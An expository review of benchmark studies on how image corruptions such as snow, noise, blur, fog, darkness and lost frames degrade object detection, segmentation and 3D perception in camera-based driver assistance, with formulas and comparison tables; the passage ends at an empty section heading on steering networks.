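# Which image perturbations do most harm to camera-based driver assistance: the experimental evidence

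## Camera-based driver assistance, perturbation families and measures of harm

Advanced driver-assistance systems warn the driver, steer, brake or hold a speed while a person stays at the wheel. Many of them depend on a forward-facing camera behind the windscreen and on neural networks that find lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in its images. Those images are often poor because low sun washes them out, dirt covers parts of them, darkness adds noise, or a camera knocked out of position shifts the scene slightly. To study the effects, researchers apply a *perturbation* (a controlled change made before the model receives the image) to a clean image and record what goes wrong. Which perturbations do most harm depends partly on the system's task and on how researchers count failures.

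### The level 2 system and its driver

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At level 2 (partial automation), the system continuously steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a consumer guide from the US road-safety regulator, describes the components. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, whereas lane keeping assistance acts only when the car is about to drift out of the lane. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a forward collision is imminent.

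The last two fall outside SAE's levels because they intervene only momentarily, but a level 2 car usually has them. Robustness researchers use "lane keeping" more broadly than the regulator does, to mean any model that steers continuously along a lane, and that is the meaning needed to describe the experiments.

The driver stays responsible because these systems are not designed to cope with everything. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving level 2 systems, the manufacturer declares the conditions in which the system can help, and the driver must watch the road and take over outside them. The regulation acknowledges that a system may fail to recognise some environmental conditions, and warns that drivers supervise a good system less closely than a bad one. China's first mandatory level 2 standard, due in force in January 2027, also requires the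 driver to watch traffic throughout; 王 (2026), in *L2强标落地*, puts the share of new passenger cars in China with such systems at 70% so far in 2026. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while keeping their eyes on the road. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement from the European road-safety campaign group ETSC, objects that the driver still carries full legal responsibility. If glare makes the system lose the lane, the driver is therefore legally responsible for dealing with it within a second or two.

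### Pipelines and single networks

Engineers can build camera-based driver assistance software in two ways. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older design, the modular pipeline. A perception module detects objects and drivable areas, a prediction module forecasts where other road users will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. An *end-to-end model* replaces these modules with one network that turns sensor input directly into driving commands or a planned path. Developers train the whole network at once, using errors in the final output to adjust every layer. Tesla moved its supervised driving software to this design in 2024, and Nebot and Berrio Perez report that several other manufacturers plan supervised end-to-end products from 2026 onwards.

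The line between pipelines and end-to-end models is blurrier than the names suggest. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term, and that many models described this way keep a good deal of internal structure. For a robustness test, the practical difference is where researchers can measure the damage. In a pipeline, they can check whether fog made the perception module miss a car, without knowing whether the system would have braked. A network that outputs only a steering angle gives them no list of detected cars to check, so they have to judge the angle or the resulting drive.

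### Where the common list of corruptions comes from

Most of the perturbations in driving research descend from a test that had nothing to do with driving. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday images, and spoiled them in 15 ways. They called the result ImageNet-C. Its corruptions fall into four categories:

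- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types of corruption comes at five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to test on these images but not train on them, because they wanted to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not been trained on. They also proposed a normalised score that divides a network's errors by those of an older network.

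Hendrycks and Dietterich measure a model's average performance on images altered by *corruptions*, which are fixed procedures applied in the same way whichever model is tested. An adversarial attack is a search for the small change to an image that most harms one particular model's performance, so it measures the worst case.

The list omits rain, shifts, rotations and changes of scale, all of which matter for a car. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the last three into a companion set, ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay stable under very slight changes. A study that uses only the 15 corruptions therefore cannot find that a misaligned camera is the worst fault, even if it is. Later researchers have adapted the corruptions to driving. In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) applied 12 corruptions, including rain, glare and a partly blocked lens, to ten short clips from a camera inside a car, again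 at five levels. Aher chose these clips because web photographs lack the viewpoint and continuous motion of a vehicle camera.

### The perturbation families

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) catalogued 38 types of perturbation, well beyond the original 15, in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. In the separate literature on camera faults, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) defined the ways a vehicle camera can fail and wrote software to generate the resulting images, in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. The perturbations in this combined work fall into eight families.

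| Family | What happens to the image | Example | Physical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Pixel values scatter at random | Gaussian noise | Sensor electronics in low light |
| Blur | Detail smears into neighbouring pixels | Motion blur | Camera moves during the exposure |
| Weather | Haze, flakes or streaks cover the scene | Fog | Water droplets in the air scatter light |
| Distortion | Small regions stretch, blend or coarsen | Pixelation | Enlargement of a low-resolution image |
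| Geometric | The whole image shifts, scales, rotates or shears | Translation | Camera out of alignment |
| Graphic pattern | Drawn shapes cover parts of the image | Black patches | Roughly, dirt on the lens; zigzag lines have no natural cause |
| Colour and tone | Colours or tonal range change | White-balance shift | Camera misjudges the colour of the light |
| Camera failure | A fault or obstruction removes part of the picture | Dead pixels | Sensor elements stop responding |

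Four of these operations have simple formulas, which show how differently they treat a lane marking. Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the clean image at column x and row y, and I′ is the perturbed image. For a colour image, the same operation applies to each colour channel.

Additive Gaussian noise gives every pixel its own random error:

I′(x, y) = I(x, y) + n(x, y), with n(x, y) drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

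The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets the severity. After adding the noise, the software clips any pixel value that falls outside the permitted range. The resulting image is grainy, but its edges stay in the same place.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, an operation known as convolution with a kernel k:

I′(x, y) = Σ k(i, j) · I(x − i, y − j), summed over all offsets i and j, with the weights k adding up to 1

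A disc-shaped blur kernel imitates a lens out of focus, and a line-shaped one imitates motion. Suppose a distant lane marking is one pixel wide and has brightness 200, while the asphalt around it has brightness 50. A horizontal motion kernel five pixels long turns the marking into a band five pixels wide with brightness (200 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 80. The difference in brightness between marking and road falls from 150 to 30. A truck that fills a third of the frame would hardly change, except at its edges.

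Fog blends the scene with the light that the haze itself scatters towards the camera, the airlight A:

I′(x, y) = t(x, y) · I(x, y) + (1 − t(x, y)) · A, with t(x, y) = e^(−β · d(x, y))

Here d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, β is the density of the fog, and t is the fraction of the object's own light that reaches the camera. With β at 0.03 per metre, 74% of the light from a car 10 metres away reaches the camera, and 22% of the light from a car 50 metres away. Ordinary photographs don't record distance, so many image filters add haze without regard to it. The fog in ImageNet-C is an example, which Hendrycks and Dietterich generate with an algorithm that draws random cloud-like patterns.

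Translation moves every pixel by the same amount:

I′(x, y) = I(x − Δx, y − Δy)

Shifting an image leaves a strip at one edge with no source pixels, which the software typically fills with black. The rest of the picture keeps its sharpness and contrast, and a person might notice nothing wrong. But a steering model estimates the car's position in the lane from where the markings fall in the frame. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways turn of one degree moves distant objects by about 17 pixels. Geometric perturbations are also harder to score than noise, because the correct answer must be adjusted to match the objects' new positions.

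The boundaries between families are partly arbitrary. Hendrycks and Dietterich class JPEG compression as "digital", Lambertenghi and colleagues class it as noise, and Aher classes it as a sensor fault. Frosted glass is a blur in ImageNet-C and weather in the later catalogue. The meaning of a claim that "weather" is the worst family therefore depends on which perturbations its author classed as weather.

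How a perturbation changes from frame to frame also matters. A filter that draws new snowflakes on every frame produces flicker, whereas a real drop stays on the lens and slides. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), a software framework for such tests, models drops and flakes as particles that persist across frames, so the same part of the road can stay hidden for a while.

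### Measures of harm

Researchers usually score models that mark out regions of an image by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. For example, if a car occupies a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. Each box covers 5,000 pixels, so the total area is 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In semantic segmentation, where the model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle, researchers compute IoU for each class and often average over the classes.

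Scoring an object detector takes a second step, because a detector can also miss an object or report one that isn't there. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a true object passes a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Each detection has a confidence value, and lowering the cut-off for accepting detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. *Average precision* summarizes this trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall.

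Lane detectors have two common scores. *Lane accuracy* is the share of true lane-line points, sampled at fixed image rows, that the model places within a tolerance, typically 20 pixels. The *F1 score* evaluates whole lines and combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). If a road has four lines and the model draws three, two of them correctly, then P is 2/3, R is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. Neither score gives extra weight to the two lines that bound the car's own lane, which the car uses to steer.

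For steering networks, the *steering-angle error* is the difference between the predicted angle and the angle a human driver chose at that moment. Studies usually average its absolute value over all images. An average of one degree can come from a steady one-degree pull to the right, or from perfect steering interrupted by occasional large errors.

Whole drives are measured by the *success rate*, the share of test drives in which the car reaches its goal. The failure rate is the remainder. Experimenters decide what counts as a failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues count one when the car leaves its lane or has not finished after 200 seconds, so a car that drives too slowly counts the same as one that runs off the road. They therefore report the two types separately. For successful drives, they track the cross-track error, which is the car's distance from the centre of the lane. Changes in this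 distance show when a car weaves without failing.

### Offline and closed-loop tests

In an *offline test*, the model processes a fixed set of images, so its outputs don't affect later images. In a *closed-loop test*, the model steers a simulated or real car, so each output changes the next image.

For example, a car might be driving at 72 km/h on a straight road, with a camera that delivers ten images a second. Glare in a single frame makes the network turn the front wheels one degree to the right. An offline test records an error of one degree. The next image comes from the original recording, in which a human kept the car in the middle of the lane, so the error doesn't change the car's position in later images.

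In a closed loop, that one frame leaves an ordinary car pointing about 0.7 degrees off course. If the network then steers straight ahead, the car drifts sideways by about 2.6 centimetres per frame. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it reaches the edge of the lane after about 33 frames, or a little over three seconds. If the network instead responds to the shifting lane markings, it steers back after a few frames and the car never strays more than a hand's breadth. The offline score is the same in both cases. The outcome is worse than either of these if the glare persists, because the errors add up and the car reaches a position near the lane edge that rarely appears in the network's training data, where its steering may be poor even on clean images.

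Researchers knew of this gap before they began to compare perturbations. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive, although a careful choice of images and error measure improved the agreement between prediction error and driving performance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether current offline practice reflects performance on the road. Researchers still use offline tests because they are cheap and safe, and because they can use real photographs, while most closed-loop tests rely on a simulator's graphics.

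In closed-loop tests, the software has to capture each camera frame, perturb it and pass it on before the next one arrives. Leonhard and colleagues require 30 frames per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. A slower filter delays the steering command, and the car may then leave its lane because of the delay rather than the altered image.

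## Object detection, segmentation and 3D perception on corrupted images

Before a car can brake for a vehicle or plan a path around it, its software has to find the vehicle in the image and work out where it is on the road. Researchers have tested both steps offline on large sets of corrupted photographs. In most of these tests, artificial snow and pixel noise do the most damage, and brightness changes do little. In some 3D models, darkness or missing images do more harm than snow, and retraining a model can also change the order.

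### The size of the loss

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severity levels to three collections of labelled photographs. PASCAL VOC and COCO hold everyday scenes, and Cityscapes holds street scenes taken from a car. The detectors had trained on clean images only. To summarise the damage, the team averaged a detector's score P over every corruption c and severity level s, and divided the result by the clean score:

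relative performance = [(1/75) · Σ P(c, s)] / P(clean)

On corrupted images, Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, where its average precision fell from 36.4 to 12.2. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. A distant car may cover only a few hundred pixels, so little is left to recognise once a corruption spoils some of them.

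The loss also depended on which part of the network developers improved. A detector has a backbone, which turns the image into numerical features, and a head, which turns those features into boxes and labels. Larger backbones raised Faster R-CNN's relative performance on COCO from 50% to 57%. More elaborate heads improved the clean score but left relative performance at about 50%, presumably because a head can't recover information that the backbone has lost. Most corruptions, though not blur, lowered the score by roughly the same number of points whichever backbone the detector had.

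How much a corruption changes the pixels was a poor guide to the harm it does. On PASCAL VOC, detectors did slightly better on corruptions that changed pixel values more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness shift almost every pixel but leave local structure intact. Impulse noise drastically reduced detection performance, although it replaces only a few pixels with extreme values.

### Texture, edges and contrast

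Backbones begin with small filters that compare neighbouring pixels, and noise upsets these comparisons. Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 30 brightness levels darker than the wall behind it. Brightening the whole image leaves the difference at 30, as long as no pixel reaches the maximum value. Fog that lets half the light through reduces the difference to 15, which makes the coat's edge harder to detect but doesn't move it.

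Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 levels gives the difference between two neighbouring pixels a random error of about 40 × √2 ≈ 57 levels. This error is larger than the contrast at the edge of the coat, so it hides the edge. If a filter instead compares the averages of two patches of 4 × 4 pixels, the error falls to about 14 levels and the coat stands out again. Noise therefore destroys fine texture well before it destroys the outline of a large object. Snowflakes, however, each cover many pixels and add sharp edges that averaging doesn't remove.

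The most detailed figures for street scenes come from segmentation. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) tested networks trained on clean Cityscapes images under 19 corruptions. Most came from ImageNet-C, and three were added to imitate cameras more closely: lens blur that grows towards the edge of the image, noise that is stronger in dark areas, and barrel distortion. Six of the twelve models were versions of DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network at the time, with different backbones. The table gives the class-averaged IoU, in percent, for one of these versions and for two networks of other designs.

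| Corruption | DeepLabv3+ (Xception-71 backbone) | PSPNet | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| Lens blur | 76.4 | 76.9 | 80.3 |
| Barrel distortion | 71.0 | 43.4 | 42.7 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 60.4 | 75.9 |
| Motion blur | 64.1 | 59.8 | 58.9 |
| Fog | 64.1 | 34.4 | 67.9 |
| JPEG compression | 40.2 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
| Frost | 20.2 | 16.2 | 32.6 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
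| Impulse noise | 10.8 | 15.4 | 2.6 |

Some type of noise was the most harmful corruption for seven of the twelve models, and snow was the most harmful for the other five. This comparison understates the effect of noise, because Kamann and Rother averaged the noise results over only the three mildest severity levels but the snow results over all five. Lens blur was the least harmful corruption for every model.

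The middle of the ranking varied much more between models. Under barrel distortion, all six versions of DeepLabv3+ had an IoU of at least 65, while the other six networks had 44 or less. Fog lowered GSCNN's score by 13 points and PSPNet's by 44, although their clean scores were similar. GSCNN had the best clean score of all twelve models and the worst score under impulse noise.

Kamann and Rother attribute the overall pattern to texture. Noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression disrupt the fine surface texture of objects, whereas blur, brightness, contrast and geometric distortion preserve more of it. Earlier work had found that image classifiers rely more on local texture than on an object's overall shape.

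An experiment by Michaelis and colleagues supports this explanation. They repainted copies of the training images in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which replaces the textures and mostly keeps the shapes. Training on both the originals and the copies raised Faster R-CNN's relative performance on Cityscapes from 33% to 47% and barely changed its score on clean images. Greater variety in the training images may account for part of the gain, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of texture.

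The network's architecture also affects how well it handles corrupted images. DeepLabv3+ uses atrous convolutions, filters that skip over neighbouring pixels and so cover a wider area. When Kamann and Rother replaced them with ordinary filters in the Xception-71 version, the clean score fell by less than a point, but the IoU under Gaussian noise fell from 14.9 to 7.7. Another variant used a component that an automated search had selected for accuracy on clean images. It scored slightly better than the original on clean images, but its IoU under impulse noise was 2.8, compared with 10.8 for the original.

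The measured harm from noise also depends on how closely the noise resembles a real camera's. The Xception-71 version kept an IoU of 50.2 under the noise that is stronger in dark areas, compared with 14.9 under plain Gaussian noise. The severity scales of the two kinds of noise aren't matched, so the size of the gap can't be interpreted precisely. But plain Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C strength may well exaggerate the noise a working camera produces at dusk.

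Fog's apparently mild effect also needs qualifying, because the usual fog filter ignores distance. Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the Cityscapes dataset with simulated fog, accounts for it. Michaelis and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on this dataset at three fog densities (β). The detector kept 83% of its clean average precision at 0.005 per metre, 69% at 0.01 and 51% at 0.02. At the highest density, 37% of the light from a car 50 metres away still reaches the camera.

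### Newer detectors and segmentation networks

The networks in these two studies date from 2019 or earlier, so their scores can't be used as estimates for cars on sale now. More recent experiments suggest that the weakness remains but its size has changed. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) covers RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, and three recent versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors. All four lost accuracy steadily on COCO as severity rose. ImageNet-C-style corruptions generally reduced their accuracy more than distortions designed for judging picture quality.

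Larger backbones made segmentation much more robust. *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* (2023) compares two versions of the Mask2Former network on general scenes, using a relative robustness score on which higher is better. For semantic segmentation, the score was 0.65 with a ResNet-50 backbone, of the kind common in 2019, and 0.87 with the much larger Swin-L backbone.

The quality of the original images can also affect which corruptions do the most harm. *WiSE-OD* (2025), which tests detectors on infrared images, found that noise did more damage on one of its two datasets, and attributes this to the poor quality of that dataset's images before corruption. For driving in particular, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) still describes the robustness of modern detectors in bad weather as insufficiently characterised.

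### From pixels to positions on the road

A box in an image doesn't give the distance to a car. 3D detectors estimate distance as well, and a corruption can spoil that estimate even when the object remains visible. For a camera with focal length f in pixels, an object of real height H at distance Z appears h pixels high:

h = f · H / Z, so Z = f · H / h

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high and 40 metres away appears 37.5 pixels high. If blur or noise makes the network estimate its height as 30 pixels, the network still detects the car but places it 50 metres away. The sideways position changes too, because it equals the distance multiplied by the car's offset from the image centre in pixels, divided by the focal length. A car 100 pixels left of centre is therefore placed 5 metres to the left instead of 4.

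Most of the relevant experiments use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving sequences of about 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras that together cover 360 degrees around the car. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted centre of the object is close enough to the true centre, measured on the ground plane. A car detected 10 metres from its true position therefore counts as both a missed car and a false alarm.

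Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, designed 27 corruptions at five severity levels and tested 24 models on three datasets. The models used cameras, LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), or both. The corruptions fall into five groups: weather, sensor noise and faults, motion, changes to individual objects, and misalignment between the camera and the LiDAR.

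The paper's main finding, that motion corruptions are the most threatening, comes mainly from models with LiDAR. One motion corruption adds errors to the record of the car's own movement, which the software needs to line up the laser points. It reduced the score of CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector, from 59.3 to 11.0. Neither this corruption nor misalignment between the camera and LiDAR affects a detector that uses only cameras.

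Snow did the most harm to all four camera-only detectors that Dong and colleagues tested on nuScenes, leaving them with 8% to 15% of their clean average precision. Impulse noise was second worst for three of them, and motion blur was second worst for the fourth, DETR3D. The strongest camera-only model was BEVFormer, which combines the six camera views and earlier frames into an overhead map of the scene. Its average precision was 41.7 on clean images, 32.8 in fog, 25.0 in rain, 19.8 under motion blur, 15.0 under Gaussian noise and 5.7 in snow.

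The snow and rain filters both add a grey layer at 30% opacity and reduce the image's brightness by 30%. They differ in the falling snow or rain they add, so the flakes probably account for most of the extra loss with the snow filter.

Under simulated strong sunlight, by contrast, three of the four models lost 2% of their score or less. But the filter draws a sun only 30 to 70 pixels in size into a picture 1,600 pixels wide. Real glare can wash out a large part of the frame, so this test is weak evidence of how the models would handle it.

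Group averages hide some of the differences between individual corruptions. For BEVFormer, the three noise corruptions average 17.3, the two motion corruptions 20.0 and the four weather corruptions 26.3. The weather average is the best of any group, which makes weather look the least harmful to this model, even though the group includes snow.

On KITTI, an older dataset with stricter scoring, the camera-only models managed only 7 to 11 points even on clean images, so their ranking there is weak evidence. Changing the size of objects by up to 20% reduced all three models to less than half a point, and was also among the more harmful changes on nuScenes. This fits the distance formula, because an ordinary car that appears 20% larger than it should at 40 metres looks like a car at 33 metres.

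### Darkness, snow and depth estimates

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested a larger set of surround-view models. Their benchmark, RoboBEV, applies eight corruptions to the nuScenes images at three severity levels. These are brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, a reduced number of colour levels, dead cameras and lost frames. (Both teams named their altered dataset nuScenes-C, but the corruptions and settings differ.)

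RoboBEV reports the nuScenes detection score, or NDS. Half of this score is average precision. The other half comes from five errors measured on the objects that the model did find, namely errors of position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is moving:

NDS = [5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e))] / 10, summed over the five errors e

Here mAP is average precision averaged over object classes. Xie and colleagues define a model's *resilience rate* as its mean NDS under a corruption divided by its clean NDS.

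Seventeen of the 22 detectors had their lowest resilience rate in snow, three in darkness and two under motion blur. Eighteen had their highest in bright images or fog. DETR3D, for example, kept 95% of its score in bright images, 93% in fog, 66% in the dark, 63% under motion blur and 45% in snow. Motion blur changed the overall distribution of pixel values the least, so the size of that change was again a poor predictor of resilience.

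Xie and colleagues attribute much of the damage from snow and darkness to errors in projecting image features into 3D space. Some surround-view models estimate a distance for every pixel and use it to place image features on the map. Others start from candidate positions in 3D space and collect the image features found where each position would appear, so they need no explicit distance estimate. In BEVDepth, which estimates distances, snow and darkness caused the largest changes in those estimates and the largest falls in the final score.

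The full results fit this account closely. In snow, the ten detectors that estimate distance kept between 14% and 31% of their clean score, while the twelve that don't kept between 36% and 59%. However, the two groups also differed in other ways. Nearly all the models in the weaker group used small images of 704 × 256 pixels, while the others used larger ones, and most of the weaker group lacked prior training on a related 3D task. When Xie and colleagues gave one of them such training, it kept 37% of its clean score in the dark, up from 29%, and 25% in snow, up from 21%. It still remained far behind the stronger group, so image size, the use of distance estimates or both must explain the rest of the gap.

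The most harmful corruption can depend on the model's backbone. SRCN3D kept 45% of its score in snow and 61% under motion blur with a ResNet backbone, but 59% in snow and 51% under motion blur with a VoVNet backbone. Models with a Swin transformer backbone were especially weak in the dark. BEVDet kept 29% of its score in the dark with a ResNet-50 backbone and 12% with a small Swin backbone, even though the Swin version scored higher on clean images.

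LiDAR prevents most of these losses, but darkened camera images can still make a model that combines the sensors perform worse than one using LiDAR alone. On clean data, BEVFusion scored 0.714 with both sensors and 0.693 with LiDAR alone. When Xie and colleagues darkened the camera images, the combined model's score fell to 0.679.

### Lost frames and dead cameras

In the dead-camera test, Xie and colleagues switched off two, four or five of the six cameras, depending on the severity level, for an average of 61%. Even a perfect detector would then miss most of the objects around the car, so much of the fall in performance follows from the test's design. The lost-frame test drops images with probabilities that also average 61%, and it reduced the performance of all 22 detectors more than the dead-camera test did.

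Xie and colleagues also tested four models on other tasks. One marks vehicles on a map seen from above, one estimates distances, and two predict which blocks of space around the car are occupied. Lost frames did the most harm to three of the four. They reduced the map model's IoU from 0.348 to 0.170, slightly below its 0.177 in snow. Snow was still the most harmful for one of the two occupancy models.

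Retraining changes the order even more. When Xie and colleagues added corrupted images to the training data of five detectors, BEVFormer's NDS rose from 0.186 to 0.381 in snow, but only from 0.302 to 0.307 with lost frames. After this training, lost frames were the worst corruption for all five detectors, because training can't restore missing images.

The gains from retraining may not carry over to other kinds of snow, because the training and test images came from the same filters. Xie and colleagues also advise against using such training when comparing models on their benchmark. The experiment does show that snow's rank as the most harmful corruption depends on the models having trained mostly in good conditions. Camera failure also has different consequences in a car with a single forward-facing camera. If that camera fails completely, no view remains, but software can easily recognise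 a black image and hand control back to the driver.

### Recent scores and a disputed order

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides newer measurements on nuScenes, with seven natural corruptions at three severity levels. The study was designed to test a repair module, but it also reports how existing models perform without the module. It scores five models on marking vehicles in an overhead map and two on 3D detection.

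The most harmful corruption in the mapping task differed from model to model. It was darkness for LSS and SimpleBEV, dead cameras for GaussianLSS, noise for BEVFormer and lost frames for DiffBEV. Some of the margins are too small to support a ranking. SimpleBEV scored 55.7 on clean images and between 16.3 and 17.7 under each of the seven corruptions. Oddly, a brighter image and several dead cameras lowered its score by almost the same amount, and Xie and colleagues found nothing like it.

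Three teams tested BEVFormer on nuScenes, so their results can be compared more directly. The table shows the percentage of its score on clean images that BEVFormer kept on corrupted ones. The first three columns of figures are for 3D detection, and the last is for the map of vehicles.

| Corruption | Dong and colleagues, average precision | Xie and colleagues, NDS | Zhuo and colleagues, NDS | Zhuo and colleagues, IoU |
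|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 14 | 36 | 58 | 60 |
| Darkness | not tested | 49 | 52 | 60 |
| Gaussian noise | 36 | not tested | 58 | 46 |
| Motion blur | 48 | 52 | not tested | not tested |
| Dead cameras | not tested | 61 | 58 | 59 |
| Lost frames | not tested | 58 | 69 | 55 |
| Fog | 79 | 79 | 67 | 54 |
| Brightness | not tested | 81 | 78 | 55 |

Snow is the worst corruption in two columns, close to the middle in the third and the mildest in the last. Part of the difference comes from how performance is scored. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, BEVFormer kept 14% of its average precision in snow but 30% of its NDS, because half of the NDS measures only the objects that the model still detects. The rest is probably because each team simulated snow with its own filter and chose its own severity levels. Fog and brightness do little harm to 3D detection in the three studies, except that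 fog causes a moderate loss in the newest one. They are among the more harmful corruptions for the vehicle map.

The repair module relies on the scene changing little between frames. It predicts the current feature map from the previous one and the car's own movement, then takes from the corrupted images only the details that agree with this prediction. Zhuo and colleagues trained it on fog, brightness, lost frames and two kinds of deliberate attack, then tested it on snow, darkness, noise and failed cameras, which were not used in training.

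With the module, BEVFormer's NDS was between 50.9 and 52.0 under all seven natural corruptions, compared with 26.7 to 40.3 without it. Scores were barely higher on the corruptions used in training than on new ones. If these results hold more widely, which corruption is worst matters much less for a car that makes good use of information from the recent past.

A prediction from earlier frames can't contain a car that has only just appeared. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge this, so their module also uses the current images. When they corrupted 50 frames in succession, the IoU of LSS with the module fell by 2% or less. But an average over all vehicles would hardly change if the module missed the few that had just entered the scene, and those may be the ones that require braking. The module also slowed BEVFormer from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second, and both speeds are too slow for a moving car.

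### The rankings compared

The table lists the most and least harmful corruptions in the five main studies. From the studies by Dong and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, it includes only the results for 3D detectors that use cameras alone.

| Study | Task | Most harmful | Least harmful | Stability across architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | Object detection | Impulse noise among the worst | Fog and brightness among the mildest | Similar losses with different backbones, except under blur |
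| Kamann and Rother | Segmentation | Noise for 7 of 12 models, snow for 5 | Lens blur for all 12 | Stable at both ends; fog, JPEG compression and barrel distortion vary widely |
| Dong and colleagues | 3D detection | Snow for all 4 models | Strong sunlight for 3 of 4 | Snow always worst; second place varies |
| Xie and colleagues | 3D detection | Snow for 17 of 22 models, darkness for 3, motion blur for 2 | Brightness or fog for 18 of 22 | Mostly stable, but the backbone can reverse snow and motion blur |
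| Zhuo and colleagues | Map of vehicles | Darkness for 2 of 5 models; noise, dead cameras and lost frames for 1 each | Lost frames for 2 of 5; fog, snow and brightness for 1 each | Unstable, often with tiny margins |

Four of the five studies support the view that corruptions that add false detail do more harm than those that shift or soften the whole image. The evidence that snow does harm is strong for models not trained on it, although all of it comes from artificial snow. The evidence that noise does harm is equally strong in segmentation and somewhat weaker in 3D detection, partly because RoboBEV doesn't include noise. None of the studies tested shifts or rotations of the whole camera image.

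### What perception scores leave out

None of these scores measures whether a car would have crashed. Average precision gives a parked car across the street the same weight as a car braking directly ahead. Some errors that lower a score would make no difference on the road. Kamann and Rother found that blur made their networks overlook distant people or confuse them with riders. Both errors reduce the IoU, but only overlooking a person is dangerous, because a car should brake for a cyclist just as for a pedestrian.

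The scores also treat each image separately, or nearly so, while a car receives many images a second. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second, and noise makes the detector miss the car ahead in half of them, at random. The chance of missing it in five particular consecutive frames, or half a second, is 0.5⁵, about 3%. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame could make up for most of these misses. Tracking helps much less if a lump of snow on the lens hides the car in every frame for five seconds. Both faults could produce the same average recall over a large set of images.

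Average precision also may not reflect a drop in confidence, because it summarises a detector's performance over all confidence cut-offs, while a car has to use a particular one. If fog lowers the confidence of every correct detection from 0.8 to 0.4 but leaves the ranking of detections unchanged, average precision stays the same. A car that ignores everything below 0.5 would no longer react to any of them. The opposite error, a false detection with high confidence, can make a car brake unnecessarily.

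Speed accounts for only a tenth of the overall score (NDS), but errors in estimating it can matter more than that, because adaptive cruise control has to track how quickly the gap to the car ahead is closing. Xie and colleagues found that these errors grew markedly even under mild lighting changes, which hardly affected the NDS of many models.

These benchmarks test recognition of objects and surfaces more than lanes. Cityscapes counts painted lane markings as part of the road, so a segmentation network can get a perfect score for the road without separating one lane from the next. The results therefore apply mainly to braking and following other vehicles.

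## Steering networks and lane detectors on altered road images

A level 2 system must also keep the car in its lane, which benchmarks for detecting cars and pedestrians hardly test. A steering network does this by converting the image directly into a steering angle, while a lane detector marks the lane lines for other software to follow. Offline tests of both suggest that lighting is a major cause of error. Changes in brightness affect steering networks, and shadows and reflections affect lane detectors. Most object detectors, by contrast, coped well with brighter images.

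### DeepTest and the metamorphic test

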